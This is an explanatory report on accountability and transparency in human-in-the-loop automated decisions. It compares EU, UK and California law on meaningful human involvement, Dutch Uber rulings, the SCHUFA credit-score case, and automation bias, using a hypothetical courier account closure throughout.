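# Accountability and Transparency of Human-in-the-Loop Systems Across Jurisdictions

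## What a human-in-the-loop system is and who takes part in it

In a human-in-the-loop system, software produces an output about a case, such as a fraud score or a recommendation to refuse a loan, and a person must act before that output takes effect. Banks, welfare agencies, employers and online platforms use such systems to decide who gets credit, benefits, work or access to an account. In a human-on-the-loop system, the software acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Both usually count as "human oversight". The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, defines that term in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can step in.

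*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to aviation, where the person is there to prevent harm; to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises grave actions; and to machine learning, where people's corrections become training data. The phrase is now used loosely. Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute, in *Humans in the loop*, apply it broadly to designs that build human oversight, intervention and collaboration into automated decision-making. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, point out that computer scientists use it both for an annotator who labels training examples and for a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object that writers now use it to suggest safety without examining what the person does, much as companies use "green" to suggest environmental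 virtue. Taking one decision and finding the point at which a person acts makes the meaning specific.

### One decision, from data to appeal

A hypothetical delivery platform is established in Ireland and has couriers in Paris, London and Los Angeles. It buys a fraud-detection model from a developer in the United States and hires an outsourcing contractor, whose reviewers in Manila confirm or reject the model's flags. When a reviewer confirms a flag, the courier's account closes and they can no longer work through the app.

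The app first records where couriers go, how long each delivery takes, which orders they cancel and what customers complain about. Real platforms collect similar data. Uber's *Colorado Deactivation and Suspension Policy* (2026) mentions phone-sensor data on speeding, identity-check photos and customer ratings, and treats a pattern of trips much longer than the GPS estimate as possible fraud. The model then gives each courier a numerical score for how closely their record resembles past cases of fraud, and the system flags couriers who score above a chosen threshold.

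Suppose a courier in Paris has taken twice the estimated time on six evenings. The model gives her a score of 0.86, which is above the threshold of 0.80, so her case joins a queue in Manila. A reviewer opens it on a screen with the score, a map of her routes and two buttons, "confirm" and "reject". The courier was late because a restaurant handed over its orders late. The restaurant's records would show this, but the screen does not include them, and the reviewer presses "confirm".

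Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. In the courier's case, these are the score, the flag, the reviewer's click and the closing of the account. The choices made at one stage limit what people can do at the next. If ten reviewers each spend seven hours a day on flags, they have 4,200 minutes in total, so with 200 flags a day each case gets 21 minutes. If a manager at the platform lowers the threshold and 600 flags arrive a day, each case gets seven minutes, even though the reviewers' instructions haven't changed.

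Uber's Colorado policy promises drivers written notice of an account closure in the app and by email. Drivers then have 30 calendar days to appeal and can submit a written account, dashcam video, audio recordings or police reports. Uber undertakes to answer within 14 days, unless circumstances outside its control require longer. In *Fairness in the driver seat*, Uber says that a real person evaluates every appeal. A driver who appeals on the day of the closure may still be off the platform for two weeks before getting an answer, and one who takes the full 30 days to appeal may be off it for about six weeks.

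### Where the person stands

Whether a reviewer is in the loop or on it depends on what happens if the reviewer does nothing. Suppose the Paris courier's flag sits unopened in the Manila queue for 24 hours. If her account stays open, the reviewer is in the loop, because the account cannot close without a click. If the account closes at the deadline, the reviewer is on the loop and could only have stopped the closure before then. The screen, buttons and job title can be the same in both cases.

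Baum and Laux describe the first kind of reviewer as a gate and the second as a switch. They find the same distinction in a well-known scale of automation. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if a person approves, and at level six it gives the person a limited time to veto it. Although the scale treats this as one more step towards autonomy, Baum and Laux consider it a change in kind, because the person must act to approve every output at level five but only to stop an output at level six.

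Baum and Laux distinguish three kinds of on-the-loop control. In synchronous control, a person watches a dashboard and can intervene at once. In asynchronous control, a person reviews past decisions, such as last week's account closures, and adjusts the model, which affects future couriers but does not reverse the old decisions. In anticipatory control, a person sets limits in advance, such as a rule that no courier with five years' service loses an account over delivery times alone, and revises them as results come in. The EU's 2019 ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI have a further category, human in command, for people who decide whether and when to use a system, as In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems* explains.

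Review on appeal does not fit clearly into any of these categories. It can reverse an individual decision, which a weekly audit does not, but only after the decision has taken effect and only for people who complain. The EDPS considers real-time oversight the most consequential kind because the person can still act before the output causes harm.

Sources disagree about the value of having a person in the loop. In Principle, a legal newsletter, treats it as the most demanding model because it takes the model to mean that the process cannot finish without a person's conscious and active involvement. Baum and Laux require only that the person's contribution be causally necessary. By their definition, a reviewer who clicks "confirm" all day without reading is in the loop, but they deny that such a person is overseeing anything. A well-prepared person watching on the loop may protect people better.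 *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts the same view. The causal definition is more useful for comparing systems because an engineer can check it from the configuration, whereas conscious involvement needs proof. It does not establish when a person's part is substantial enough to count in law, or how often reviewers catch errors.

One pipeline can also contain several arrangements, so whether a human is in the loop has to be asked about each decision separately. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the Dutch data protection authority found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently closed some accounts when the low ratings persisted. Uber has appealed. In Euronext's *Dutch regulator fines Uber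 966 million automating driver suspensions*, the company replies that it never automated permanent closures and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. By Uber's own account, then, a human was in the loop for permanent closures but not for the suspensions that came before them.

Interviewees in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed almost unanimously that human in the loop is the default today, and many expected a move to human on the loop as confidence in the systems grows. One of them, speaking of the energy industry, wanted people in the loop at the start and then an incremental release. These interview responses are limited evidence of how fast platforms or welfare offices will follow.

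### Who controls what

In the courier example six parties take part, and the one who presses the button controls rather little.

The developer, called the provider in EU law, builds the model and decides which data it uses, what the score means and what reasons the review screen can display. The EU's 2024 AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them. In Principle notes that the provider's choices of architecture and functions will largely determine how people oversee the system later.

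The deployer, here the Irish platform, uses the model to make decisions about people. It sets the threshold, writes the rule that a confirmed flag closes an account, drafts the notice and runs the appeal. It also chooses the reviewers or the company that selects them. The AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

The outsourcing contractor between the platform and the reviewer is easy to overlook because its name does not appear in any notice. TaskUs, one such contractor, says in an annual report reproduced by Docoh that it works with clients to customise the reviewers' tools, and that its quality staff continually check employees' decisions and follow up with coaching and performance management. Such a contractor influences how fast reviewers work and what counts as a mistake. Large technology companies often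 outsource content moderation, and the EDPS reports that reviewers doing this work must judge flagged material within seconds.

The reviewer confirms, changes or rejects the system's output in individual cases. How freely reviewers can use that power depends on the people above them. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support, and its advisers had the authority to override it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports that heavy workloads and poor training made this difficult, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

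The affected person, the courier, supplies most of the data by working and may not know that a model scores it. The courier's first chance to add anything is usually the appeal. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary of a 2023 ruling by the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, describes software that applied dozens of rules to detect fraud and two members of Uber's risk team who took the final step. For three of the four drivers, the court saw no evidence that Uber had contacted them or let them give their side, and it held that those three account closures were based solely on automated processing.

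Regulators are outside the system and often get involved years later. They can demand documents, impose fines and, under the AI Act, order a dangerous and non-compliant system off the market. They depend on somebody noticing a problem. The Dutch case against Uber began with complaints from 171 French drivers, which a human rights league passed to the French data protection authority, the CNIL. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber has its main European establishment in the Netherlands. The CNIL helped to analyse the evidence and examine the draft decision, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions*.

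### Responsibility, accountability, liability and transparency

When a closure is wrong, people who ask who is "responsible" may mean any of four things. Responsibility in the narrow sense means deserving blame for the harm. Accountability is a duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can impose consequences. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty. Transparency means that people outside the organisation can find out how it decides. The four often occur together, but each can occur alone.

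Suppose a reviewer in Manila confirms a flag against a courier, knowing it is wrong, because she wants to go home. She is to blame, but nobody outside the office ever hears of it. If the contractor keeps no record of who confirmed each flag, nobody can require her to explain her decision. If the law shields employees from claims over their decisions at work, she is not liable to the courier.

A person can be accountable for something without being to blame for it. Suppose a manager who joined the platform last week has to justify last year's closures to the board, which can dismiss her if it dislikes her answers. She had no part in the closures and owes the couriers nothing. The meeting is private, so the couriers learn nothing from it.

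An insurer that has agreed to cover the platform's losses may have to pay for the couriers' missing earnings. This is liability alone, because the insurer did not cause the closures, does not have to justify them, and publishes nothing. If a platform chose to post monthly counts of closures and successful appeals where no law required it, that would be transparency alone. Anyone could read the figures, but publishing them would not oblige anyone to justify the closures or pay for them, and the figures would not show who, if anyone, did wrong.

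Adding a reviewer can further separate responsibility for a decision from control over it. Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, software compared tax data with the income that welfare recipients had reported and generated debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but the EDPS reports that many processed them without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume over accuracy. The people who made checking impractical were not the staff who had to do it. The EDPS warns more generally that organisations should not use a human in the process to deflect accountability for what the system decides.

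### Three questions about one closure

The courier in Paris sees none of this. She gets a message that her account has been closed for fraud, and she wants to recover the account and the money she has lost.

The account holder's first difficulty is finding out who is responsible for closing her account. The reviewer acted on what the screen showed, the contractor did what its contract required, the developer only sold the score, and the platform can say that a person confirmed the flag.

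The people involved in one system may be in different places and subject to different rules. In the Amsterdam case, Uber's reviewers were in Kraków, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023* case summary, and in the later case the drivers were French and the regulator Dutch, but all of these places share one data protection law. The invented platform's couriers are not all covered by one law. A courier in London and a courier in Los Angeles may lose their accounts through the same model and the same reviewer, but have different rights to a human decision, an explanation or an appeal.

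Someone also has to be able to check the review, and the relevant information is divided among four parties. The developer in the United States knows how the model produces its scores. The contractor in Manila knows how long the reviewer had the case open and how many flags she rejected that week. The platform in Ireland has the record of the closure, and the courier has the message on her phone.

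## When a person's part in a decision counts as human involvement

The courier's account in the example could not have closed without a reviewer's click, but that click may not count as human involvement in law. This matters because the EU, the UK and California impose special duties on organisations that take important decisions about people by machine alone. *Humans in the lead* (2026), by the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI), which works with the city's councils, describes two roles for human review. It determines whether a decision is "solely automated", and data protection law may also require it. A reviewer who examines a flag before the account closes may keep the decision from being solely automated. If the courier appeals, a reviewer often hears the case because the original decision was solely automated.

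### Three legal definitions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, covers decisions "based solely on automated processing, including profiling" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Profiling means the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics, such as reliability at work. Closing a worker's account easily has such an effect. BDK Advokati reports that in the 2023 Uber case, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found a legal effect because Uber had ended the drivers' contracts, and a considerable practical effect because they could no longer work through the app.

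The GDPR does not define "solely" in Article 22. In the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), the EU's data protection regulators rejected the literal reading, under which one click by one employee would take a decision outside the article. The Working Party's successor endorsed the guidelines in 2018. IAPP's *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR* explains that a decision falls outside the article if a person weighs other factors before making it, but not if employees rubber-stamp automatically generated profiles. The regulators also treated Article 22 as a prohibition with exceptions, where others had seen only a right that each person must invoke. According to Rijo's *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026), the European Commission later tried to change the regulators' reading.

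In the UK, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* put this test into statute by replacing Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The Act does not define "meaningful", but a minister can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations specifying kinds of case that do or do not have meaningful human involvement.

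Organisations have to look to the UK's data protection regulator, until recently the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), for detail. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft updated on 31 March, lists five criteria that a reviewer should apply in every decision about a person. The ICO closed its consultation on the draft and scheduled the final version for winter 2026. The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September, as the government announced in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The Commission still called its guidance on automated decisions "forthcoming" in *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November.

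The California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations apply to automated decision-making technology, which they define as technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace or substantially replace human decision-making. A business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement, which the regulations define by three requirements. The state approved the regulations on 23 September 2025, and the duties attached to this technology begin on 1 January 2027, as Rijo notes.

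The table compares what each text requires of a reviewer. The EU column draws on the guidelines and the summary in Hunton's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*.

| | EU guidelines | UK draft guidance | California regulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Authority to change the decision | Discretion and authority to alter the decision | Authority to make or change the decision on the basis of the reviewer's analysis |
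| Understanding | Competence to change the decision | Training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | Knowledge of how to interpret and use the output |
| Information | All the relevant data | The relevant data and factors on which the decision was based | The output and any other information relevant to making or changing the decision |
| Influence | Actual influence on the result | Ability to influence the outcome | No separate requirement |
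| Timing | No separate requirement | Early enough to affect the outcome, and before the decision applies to the person | No separate requirement |

None of these texts sets a minimum time per case or a minimum override rate. A reviewer who investigates 50 flags and confirms them all may therefore be meaningfully involved in every decision. Rejecting every tenth flag without reading it is not meaningful involvement.

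The UK Act contains a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process includes no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". The opportunity does not have to be used, so if this test governed the delivery platform, the closures would not count as entirely automated even if a reviewer let every flag lapse unopened.

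### How California narrowed its definition

California's agency began with a much broader rule. Its first draft, in late 2023, covered systems that make or execute a decision or "facilitate" human decision-making. The formal proposal of November 2024 narrowed the facilitation part to technology that substantially facilitates human decisions, meaning that its output is a key factor in those decisions. The agency's example was a score that a human reviewer uses as a primary factor in a significant decision. During 2025, after objections from business groups and the state's governor, the agency dropped the facilitation part and kept only technology that replaces human decision-making.

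Under the 2024 proposal, the rules would have covered the case of a courier in Los Angeles if the fraud score was a key factor in closing her account, however carefully the reviewer worked. Under the final text, the same use of the score falls outside the definition if the reviewer is careful. The earlier wording would have covered many more ordinary office tools, and businesses would have had to comply even where their staff made good decisions. The final wording removes that requirement, but coverage now depends on how reviewers actually work, which the courier cannot observe.

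### The same reviewers before two Dutch courts

Two Amsterdam courts reached different conclusions about the same Uber review team. Uber had closed the accounts of four drivers for alleged fraud, and the drivers argued that the decisions were solely automated. Uber closed an account only after two members of its risk team agreed, according to WageIndicator's March 2021 case summary. De Clercq, a Dutch law firm, reports that Uber told the court this team investigated the facts behind each fraud signal, using internal protocols and its own experience. The district court accepted this explanation on 11 March 2021 and found meaningful human intervention.

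The court relied on Uber's description of its own procedure. EU Law Analysis (2021), a legal blog, connects the outcome with a rule of Dutch civil procedure under which a court treats a fact as established if one party asserts it and the other does not sufficiently dispute it. The rule works well when both parties know what happened, but a driver who has received only a notice of account closure cannot know what two employees in another country looked at.

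Two weeks earlier, the same district court had reached the opposite result for six other drivers. Uber, which said it had not known about the case, did not appear, and the court ruled by default that the dismissals were "based solely on automated processing" (ITV News, *Dutch court orders Uber to reinstate six drivers fired for app fraud*, 2021). In both cases the court accepted an account that the other side had not effectively challenged, so neither ruling is good evidence of how the risk team worked.

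On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed the March 2021 finding for three of the four drivers. Uber again pointed to its two employees and to protocols that required them to look beyond the software's information. This time the judges wanted to know how the employees had influenced these particular decisions, and BDK Advokati reports that Uber did not explain. Uber said that its team in Kraków had investigated each case manually, but WageIndicator notes that it gave no examples or figures for cases in which the team had contacted a driver after a temporary block and decided based on that conversation. The court found that Uber had not shown the review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". The last lines of WageIndicator's summary state the opposite result, but this contradicts both the reasoning it describes and the other lawyers' accounts.

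The fourth driver lost on this point. The company, software, team and protocols were the same, but Uber said, without contradiction, that it had interviewed this driver in person before closing the account. It had also told the driver what conduct led to the closure, while its messages to the other three gave no specifics. The court found it sufficiently plausible that a human had actually intervened. Fountain Court Chambers, one of whose barristers advised the drivers' lawyer, describes the judgment as rejecting Uber's attempt to rely on humans in the loop. That is accurate for three drivers, but the fourth result means that the court did not object to the review team itself.

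An interview is good evidence of involvement because it gives the reviewer information that the software lacks. In the Paris example, a short call would have revealed the restaurant's delays. But no text in the table requires an interview, and the Dutch court did not need to find that an interview could have changed the outcome in its case. A company could also decide every case first and then hold a five-minute call. The ruling is most useful because the court did not treat two employees, a requirement that they agree, and written instructions to investigate as proof of involvement.

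### When the score is already the decision

While the Dutch courts examined the role of people who acted after the software had produced its result, the Court of Justice of the European Union examined the score itself in its SCHUFA ruling of 7 December 2023 (C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit bureau that calculates how likely people are to repay and sells the result to banks. A bank had refused a person a loan after SCHUFA gave them a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The referring German court reported that banks refused consumer loans in almost every case where the applicant had a poor score.

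The Court of Justice held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision when a lender or other third party "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the bank answerable for the decision could not explain the score, and the bureau that could explain it would not have made a decision. Rijo notes that the ruling brought credit bureaus, as well as lenders, under Article 22.

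If the American developer calculates the couriers' fraud scores and sells them to the platform, its role resembles SCHUFA's. Suppose the Manila reviewers receive 200 flags in a day and reject two, an override rate of 1%. A court could take that as a sign that the reviewers draw strongly on the score. But the rate would be the same if the model were nearly always right and the reviewers had independently investigated every flag. The court in the SCHUFA case set no percentage, and a high rate of agreement means little without evidence of how the reviewers reached their decisions.

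The "draws strongly" test resembles the "key factor" test that California abandoned. Both depend on how much weight the machine's output carries, so review by a conscientious person does not automatically take a decision outside the rules. If a US business sells scores in both places, the same score may therefore count as an automated decision in Germany but fall outside the rules in California because a competent reviewer uses it alongside other evidence.

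### Hard cases

**Spot checks.** Suppose the platform closes 190 of the 200 flagged accounts automatically and a reviewer examines the other ten first. The ICO considers ad hoc spot checks insufficient because the decisions that nobody checks have no meaningful human involvement. The EU and California texts also concern the individual decision, so under them, too, ten decisions would probably have human involvement and 190 would not.

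If no account can close until the reviewer has examined ten flags and pressed a button releasing all 200, she is in the loop for every closure under Baum and Laux's causal definition, because they treat any mandatory sign-off as a gate, however routine. But she still knows nothing about 190 of the couriers, so those decisions remain solely automated under the ICO's criteria.

The ICO gives the example of a bank whose system decides whether to offer customers a higher credit limit, with a person reviewing the decision only if the customer challenges it. The ICO concludes that this decision lacks meaningful human involvement. A reviewer has to act before the decision applies to the person and while it can still be changed.

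The structure of the EU's Article 22 also suggests that the availability of human intervention after a decision does not make the original decision human. The article gives people a right to that intervention when a solely automated decision rests on a contract or on consent. If having the right meant that the decision was no longer solely automated, the right would no longer apply. The UK's Article 22C has the same structure. California's definition also concerns how the business made the decision, although its regulations give a human appeal a separate role in the duties the business then has.

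Timing also matters. If a platform immediately and automatically suspends an account, and a person decides the next day whether to close it, that person may be fully involved in the closure but had no part in the suspension. The suspension can itself be significant. The ICO gives the similar example of an automated freeze on a bank account for suspected fraud, which can affect the customer's finances and have knock-on effects elsewhere.

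A reviewer may have full authority to reject a flag, but if her screen shows only a score of 0.86 and two buttons, she has no basis for rejecting it. Her involvement therefore fails the information requirement in all three jurisdictions.

The Paris reviewer is a harder case, because she could also see a map of the routes. Under the UK draft, she should consider the relevant data and factors "on which the decision was based". If the model used only routes and times, she arguably did. California's text also covers any other information relevant to making or changing the decision, and the EU guidelines cover all the relevant data. The restaurant's records fit both descriptions. It remains unsettled how far a reviewer must go to find evidence that her employer has not shown her, and this may be the most important part of the definition for a courier with an innocent explanation.

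Someone at the platform chose the threshold of 0.80, and every closure reflects that choice. The ICO does not count setting the threshold as human involvement, because people design a system long before it decides anything about a particular person. Typing in the data does not count either if the system then makes the decision.

But the ICO's draft also makes an exception for simple rules, whose automatic application it does not regard as a decision by the system. It gives the example of a business that accepts only certain payment cards, where a human made the decision and the machine applies it. By contrast, a system that assesses a prospective tenant's letting history, ratings and behaviour is making a judgement about the person. The courier's fraud score is clearly a judgement of this kind. A rule that closes any account after six late deliveries in a month is harder to classify, because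 it uses personal data but only counts late deliveries.

EU regulators treated simple rules more strictly. In its guidelines, the Article 29 Working Party gave speeding fines based purely on camera evidence as an example of automated decision-making that need not involve profiling, even though a speed limit is a simple rule written by a human. A platform that replaced its fraud model with a fixed count of late deliveries might therefore have a better argument for human involvement in the UK than in France.

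### The avoidance argument

Critics of laws that depend on the absence of a human worry that firms can escape them cheaply. The argument has four premises:

1. The special duties apply only to decisions without human involvement.
2. A nominal reviewer costs little.
3. People outside the firm cannot see what the reviewer does.
4. The duties cost the firm more than the reviewer does.

A firm can therefore save money by adding a reviewer who changes nothing, and the people affected will be unable to tell.

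The courier example supports the premise that nominal review takes far less time than careful review. Careful review of 200 flags, at 21 minutes each, fills the working day of ten reviewers. Nominal review, at ten seconds each, takes one reviewer about 33 minutes, which is less than 1% of the time. The platform's records will contain 200 human confirmations in either case.

All three definitions require more than a person's presence, and a ten-second click does not satisfy any of them. Under the texts, then, the premise about the law's scope is wrong, and a nominal reviewer makes no legal difference. This does not affect the premise about visibility. The firm will still tell couriers that a person made the decision, and a courier who doubts it must find a way to challenge a review they could not see. The four Uber drivers were in this position when they lost in 2021, and three of them won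 only on appeal, two years later.

The drivers' success weakens the argument, because the appeal court did not expect them to reconstruct what had happened in Kraków and instead held Uber's failure to explain the review against the company. If other courts do the same, a review that outsiders cannot see becomes a risk for the firm, which has to produce evidence that only a real review would leave behind. The ICO's draft similarly tells organisations to record how a human took part. A record containing only a name and a time would not have shown the Dutch judges whether the review was real.

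Under SCHUFA, by contrast, producing a score may already be an automated decision if reviewers draw strongly on it, and adding a nominal reviewer afterwards cannot undo that. This works well against the crudest form of avoidance, because a reviewer who always clicks "confirm" draws on the score as strongly as possible. It works less well when a reviewer spends two minutes on each case and rejects one flag in ten, because someone must then work out how strongly the reviewer relied on the score.

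Others reply that decisions outside these rules are still subject to other law. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, accepts that the UK safeguards do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even where AI strongly influences the outcome. For public authorities, however, Huq points to a duty that the House of Lords set out in the *Tameside* case in 1976. A minister had ordered a council to carry out a school reorganisation without establishing whether the council's own plan was workable. The judges considered whether he had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. Huq argues that an official who relies substantially on an AI recommendation may likewise have to look into whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as checking the facts of the case.

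This would help a benefits claimant more than a courier, since the duty binds public authorities. Even in the claimant's case, a court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is demanding enough where AI contributes significantly to a decision. Huq thinks the standard can adapt, because information about a system's reliability becomes more central as officials rely more on the system. According to LOTI, many automated decisions outside the special rules still require human review and transparency under wider data protection law or public-sector rules.

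What a firm gains by involving a person in a decision also varies by jurisdiction. In the EU, a solely automated decision with significant effects is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. A firm that cannot use any of these exceptions has a strong motive to involve a person. The UK now permits most such decisions if the firm provides safeguards, with tighter limits where sensitive data such as health or ethnicity is involved. A British platform may reasonably prefer to admit that its decisions are automated and provide an appeal, rather than employ people to review every decision. The UK reform may therefore have reduced avoidance of the rules on automated decisions by making those rules less restrictive.

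The best evidence on firms' behaviour suggests that they misunderstand the law more than they deliberately avoid it. The ICO spoke with 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. According to Chambers, a legal publisher, its key finding was that many such employers are likely to be relying on solely automated decisions without realising it. In a draft assessment of its guidance's effects, the ICO (2026) also refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Interviews with 30 employers cannot establish how common the problem is, and a firm that was deliberately using nominal reviewers would be unlikely to tell its regulator. But an applicant rejected by a machine loses the same safeguards whether the employer misunderstood the law or planned around it.

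Adding a nominal reviewer gives a firm a plausible claim that its decision falls outside these laws. The claim is wrong, but someone else must spend time and money to defeat it. How serious this is depends mainly on who has to produce the evidence. In the UK, a minister could help by using the power to define meaningful involvement to rule out particular arrangements, such as review of a score alone, but could also use it to approve them.

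### A link in the decision and a check on it

Even a reviewer who satisfies all these definitions may not be overseeing the system. Baum and Laux call a person's involvement constitutive when the person acts as a gate, and corrective when the person acts as a switch. The Manila reviewer's involvement is constitutive. A supervisor's involvement is corrective when she notices that 40 of the day's flags come from one slow restaurant and suspends the fraud rule for its orders. Her work can also extend to the model, the review screen, the reviewers and their targets.

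The difference between deciding cases and checking how they are decided matters because the reviewer is part of what needs checking. If she confirms flags too quickly, another confirmation from her will not reveal that fault. The same person can hold both roles, and Baum and Laux treat this as a problem designers must address. For instance, a platform might have reviewers decide cases in the morning and examine a colleague's decisions in the afternoon.

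Baum and Laux find the same division in EU law. Many readers take Article 22 of the GDPR to call for a person in the loop, while Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight, which Baum and Laux regard as a form of corrective involvement. The person overseeing the system must be prepared and able to intervene effectively. A platform could meet the first requirement but not the second if its reviewers investigate every flag carefully, so that no closure is solely automated, but nobody has the authority to switch off a model that has begun to flag couriers for delays caused by roadworks.

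Suppose couriers' flagged accounts close after 24 hours unless a supervisor intervenes, and she keeps five of 200 open. The other 195 close without any action from her. If she never opened those files, those closures are solely automated under all three definitions, however good her work on the other five.

Now suppose she read all 200 files and deliberately let 195 closures go ahead. Baum and Laux hold that her decision not to intervene made no causal difference to those closures, since they would have happened anyway, but they add that her watching still mattered because she would have stopped a faulty closure. A lawyer applying the ICO's criteria could reasonably find meaningful involvement in all 200 cases, because she assessed each one in time and had the power to change it. The causal and legal tests give different results here, as they do in the batch release, but in the opposite direction,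 because there one button made a reviewer necessary to 190 decisions that she knew nothing about.

A person who reads the file may also not form an independent opinion. Baum and Laux distinguish arrangements in which the person and the machine each form a judgement from those in which the person's judgement depends on how the machine represents the case. Their example of the first kind is a radiologist who examines a scan and the patient's history alongside the software's marks. The Manila reviewer is closer to the second kind, because the case is already labelled as suspected fraud when the reviewer opens it, and that label affects how the reviewer sees the evening's routes.

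## Whether human reviewers catch the machine's errors

If the Manila reviewer confirms a flag although the map suggests an innocent explanation, she may be showing automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it to be wrong. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes two forms: errors of commission, in which people act on bad advice despite contrary evidence, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system raised no alarm. The Manila reviewers mostly risk errors of commission, because a dishonest courier who scores below 0.80 never enters their queue.

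### Why people follow a wrong output

People who start from a machine's score tend to stay too close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without an AI's marks. Where the AI had marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without it. The shift among inexperienced readers is large, but nine readers are too few to show that experience generally protects people.

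Health Education England, which trained staff for the National Health Service, names time pressure and lack of confidence as possible causes. With seven minutes per flag, the Manila reviewer can study the map but probably cannot reach the restaurant. Agreeing is also quicker, because she needs a reason to reject a flag but can rely on the score to confirm it.

Checking feels pointless when errors are rare. If 95 of every 100 flags are correct, a reviewer who confirms every flag without reading it is still right 95% of the time. She also gets little feedback on her mistakes, because a courier she wrongly bans disappears from her screen and another team may hear the appeal. Practice alone may not make reviewers better at catching errors. Researchers report in The Parliament Magazine that people in an experiment did not learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even with an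 explanation of how the algorithm worked.

Reviewers may also have good reason to agree with the machine. A manager can count rejected flags the same day, while a wrongful closure comes to light weeks later, if ever. If the contractor's quality staff treat every departure from the score as a possible mistake, confirming the flag is the safest choice, as in the Polish job centres where managers discouraged overrides. Training a reviewer to resist automation bias would not help in that case, because she may already know that the flag is wrong.

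People also reject good advice from algorithms, which researchers call algorithm aversion. A reviewer who distrusts the model may catch more of its errors but also wrongly change more of its correct outputs, so any measure of review has to count both.

### The error left after review

Let *e* be the share of the model's outputs that are wrong and *d* the detection rate, the share of those wrong outputs that reviewers correct. Let *f* be the wrongful override rate, the share of correct outputs that reviewers change. After review, the remaining errors are the ones reviewers missed and the ones they introduced:

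error after review = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Suppose reviewers detect 40% of errors and wrongly override 3% of correct outputs. The table applies these rates to 10,000 outputs from two models.

| | Model wrong in 5% of cases | Model wrong in 10% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 500 | 1,000 |
| Errors that reviewers correct | 200 | 400 |
| Errors that reviewers miss | 300 | 600 |
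| Correct outputs that reviewers spoil | 285 | 270 |
| Errors after review | 585 (5.85%) | 870 (8.7%) |

The same reviewers improve the poorer model's results but worsen the better model's. If *e* is the model's error rate, *d* the share of errors that reviewers correct, and *f* the share of correct outputs that they make wrong, review reduces error only when *ed* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*, or when *e* exceeds *f*/(*d* + *f*). For these reviewers, that threshold is about 7%. If the model were wrong in only 1% of cases, they could correct every error and still leave 2.97% of outputs wrong, because they would make 3% of the correct ones wrong.

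The override rate does not show whether reviewers' changes are correct. In the 5% case, reviewers change 485 outputs, or 4.85%, and most of those changes are mistakes. A team that corrected 485 of the 500 errors and introduced no new ones would have the same override rate but leave an error rate of 0.15%.

The formula weights all errors equally, but they are rarely equally harmful. At the delivery platform, a missed error costs an honest courier her income, while a wrongful override lets a dishonest one keep working. If the first is five times as harmful as the second, review reduces the harm in the 5% case from 2,500 units to 1,785, so it is worthwhile even though the number of errors rises.

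Measuring whether reviewers catch errors requires knowing which outputs are wrong. Some cases have a factual answer, such as whether a courier committed fraud. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives hiring as a harder case, because the developer and the deployer's overseers may disagree about what a fair decision is. Without an agreed right answer, it is difficult to prove that a machine has unduly influenced a reviewer, and expert testimony may be the only workable evidence for now.

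### Forty clinicians and 200 knee scans

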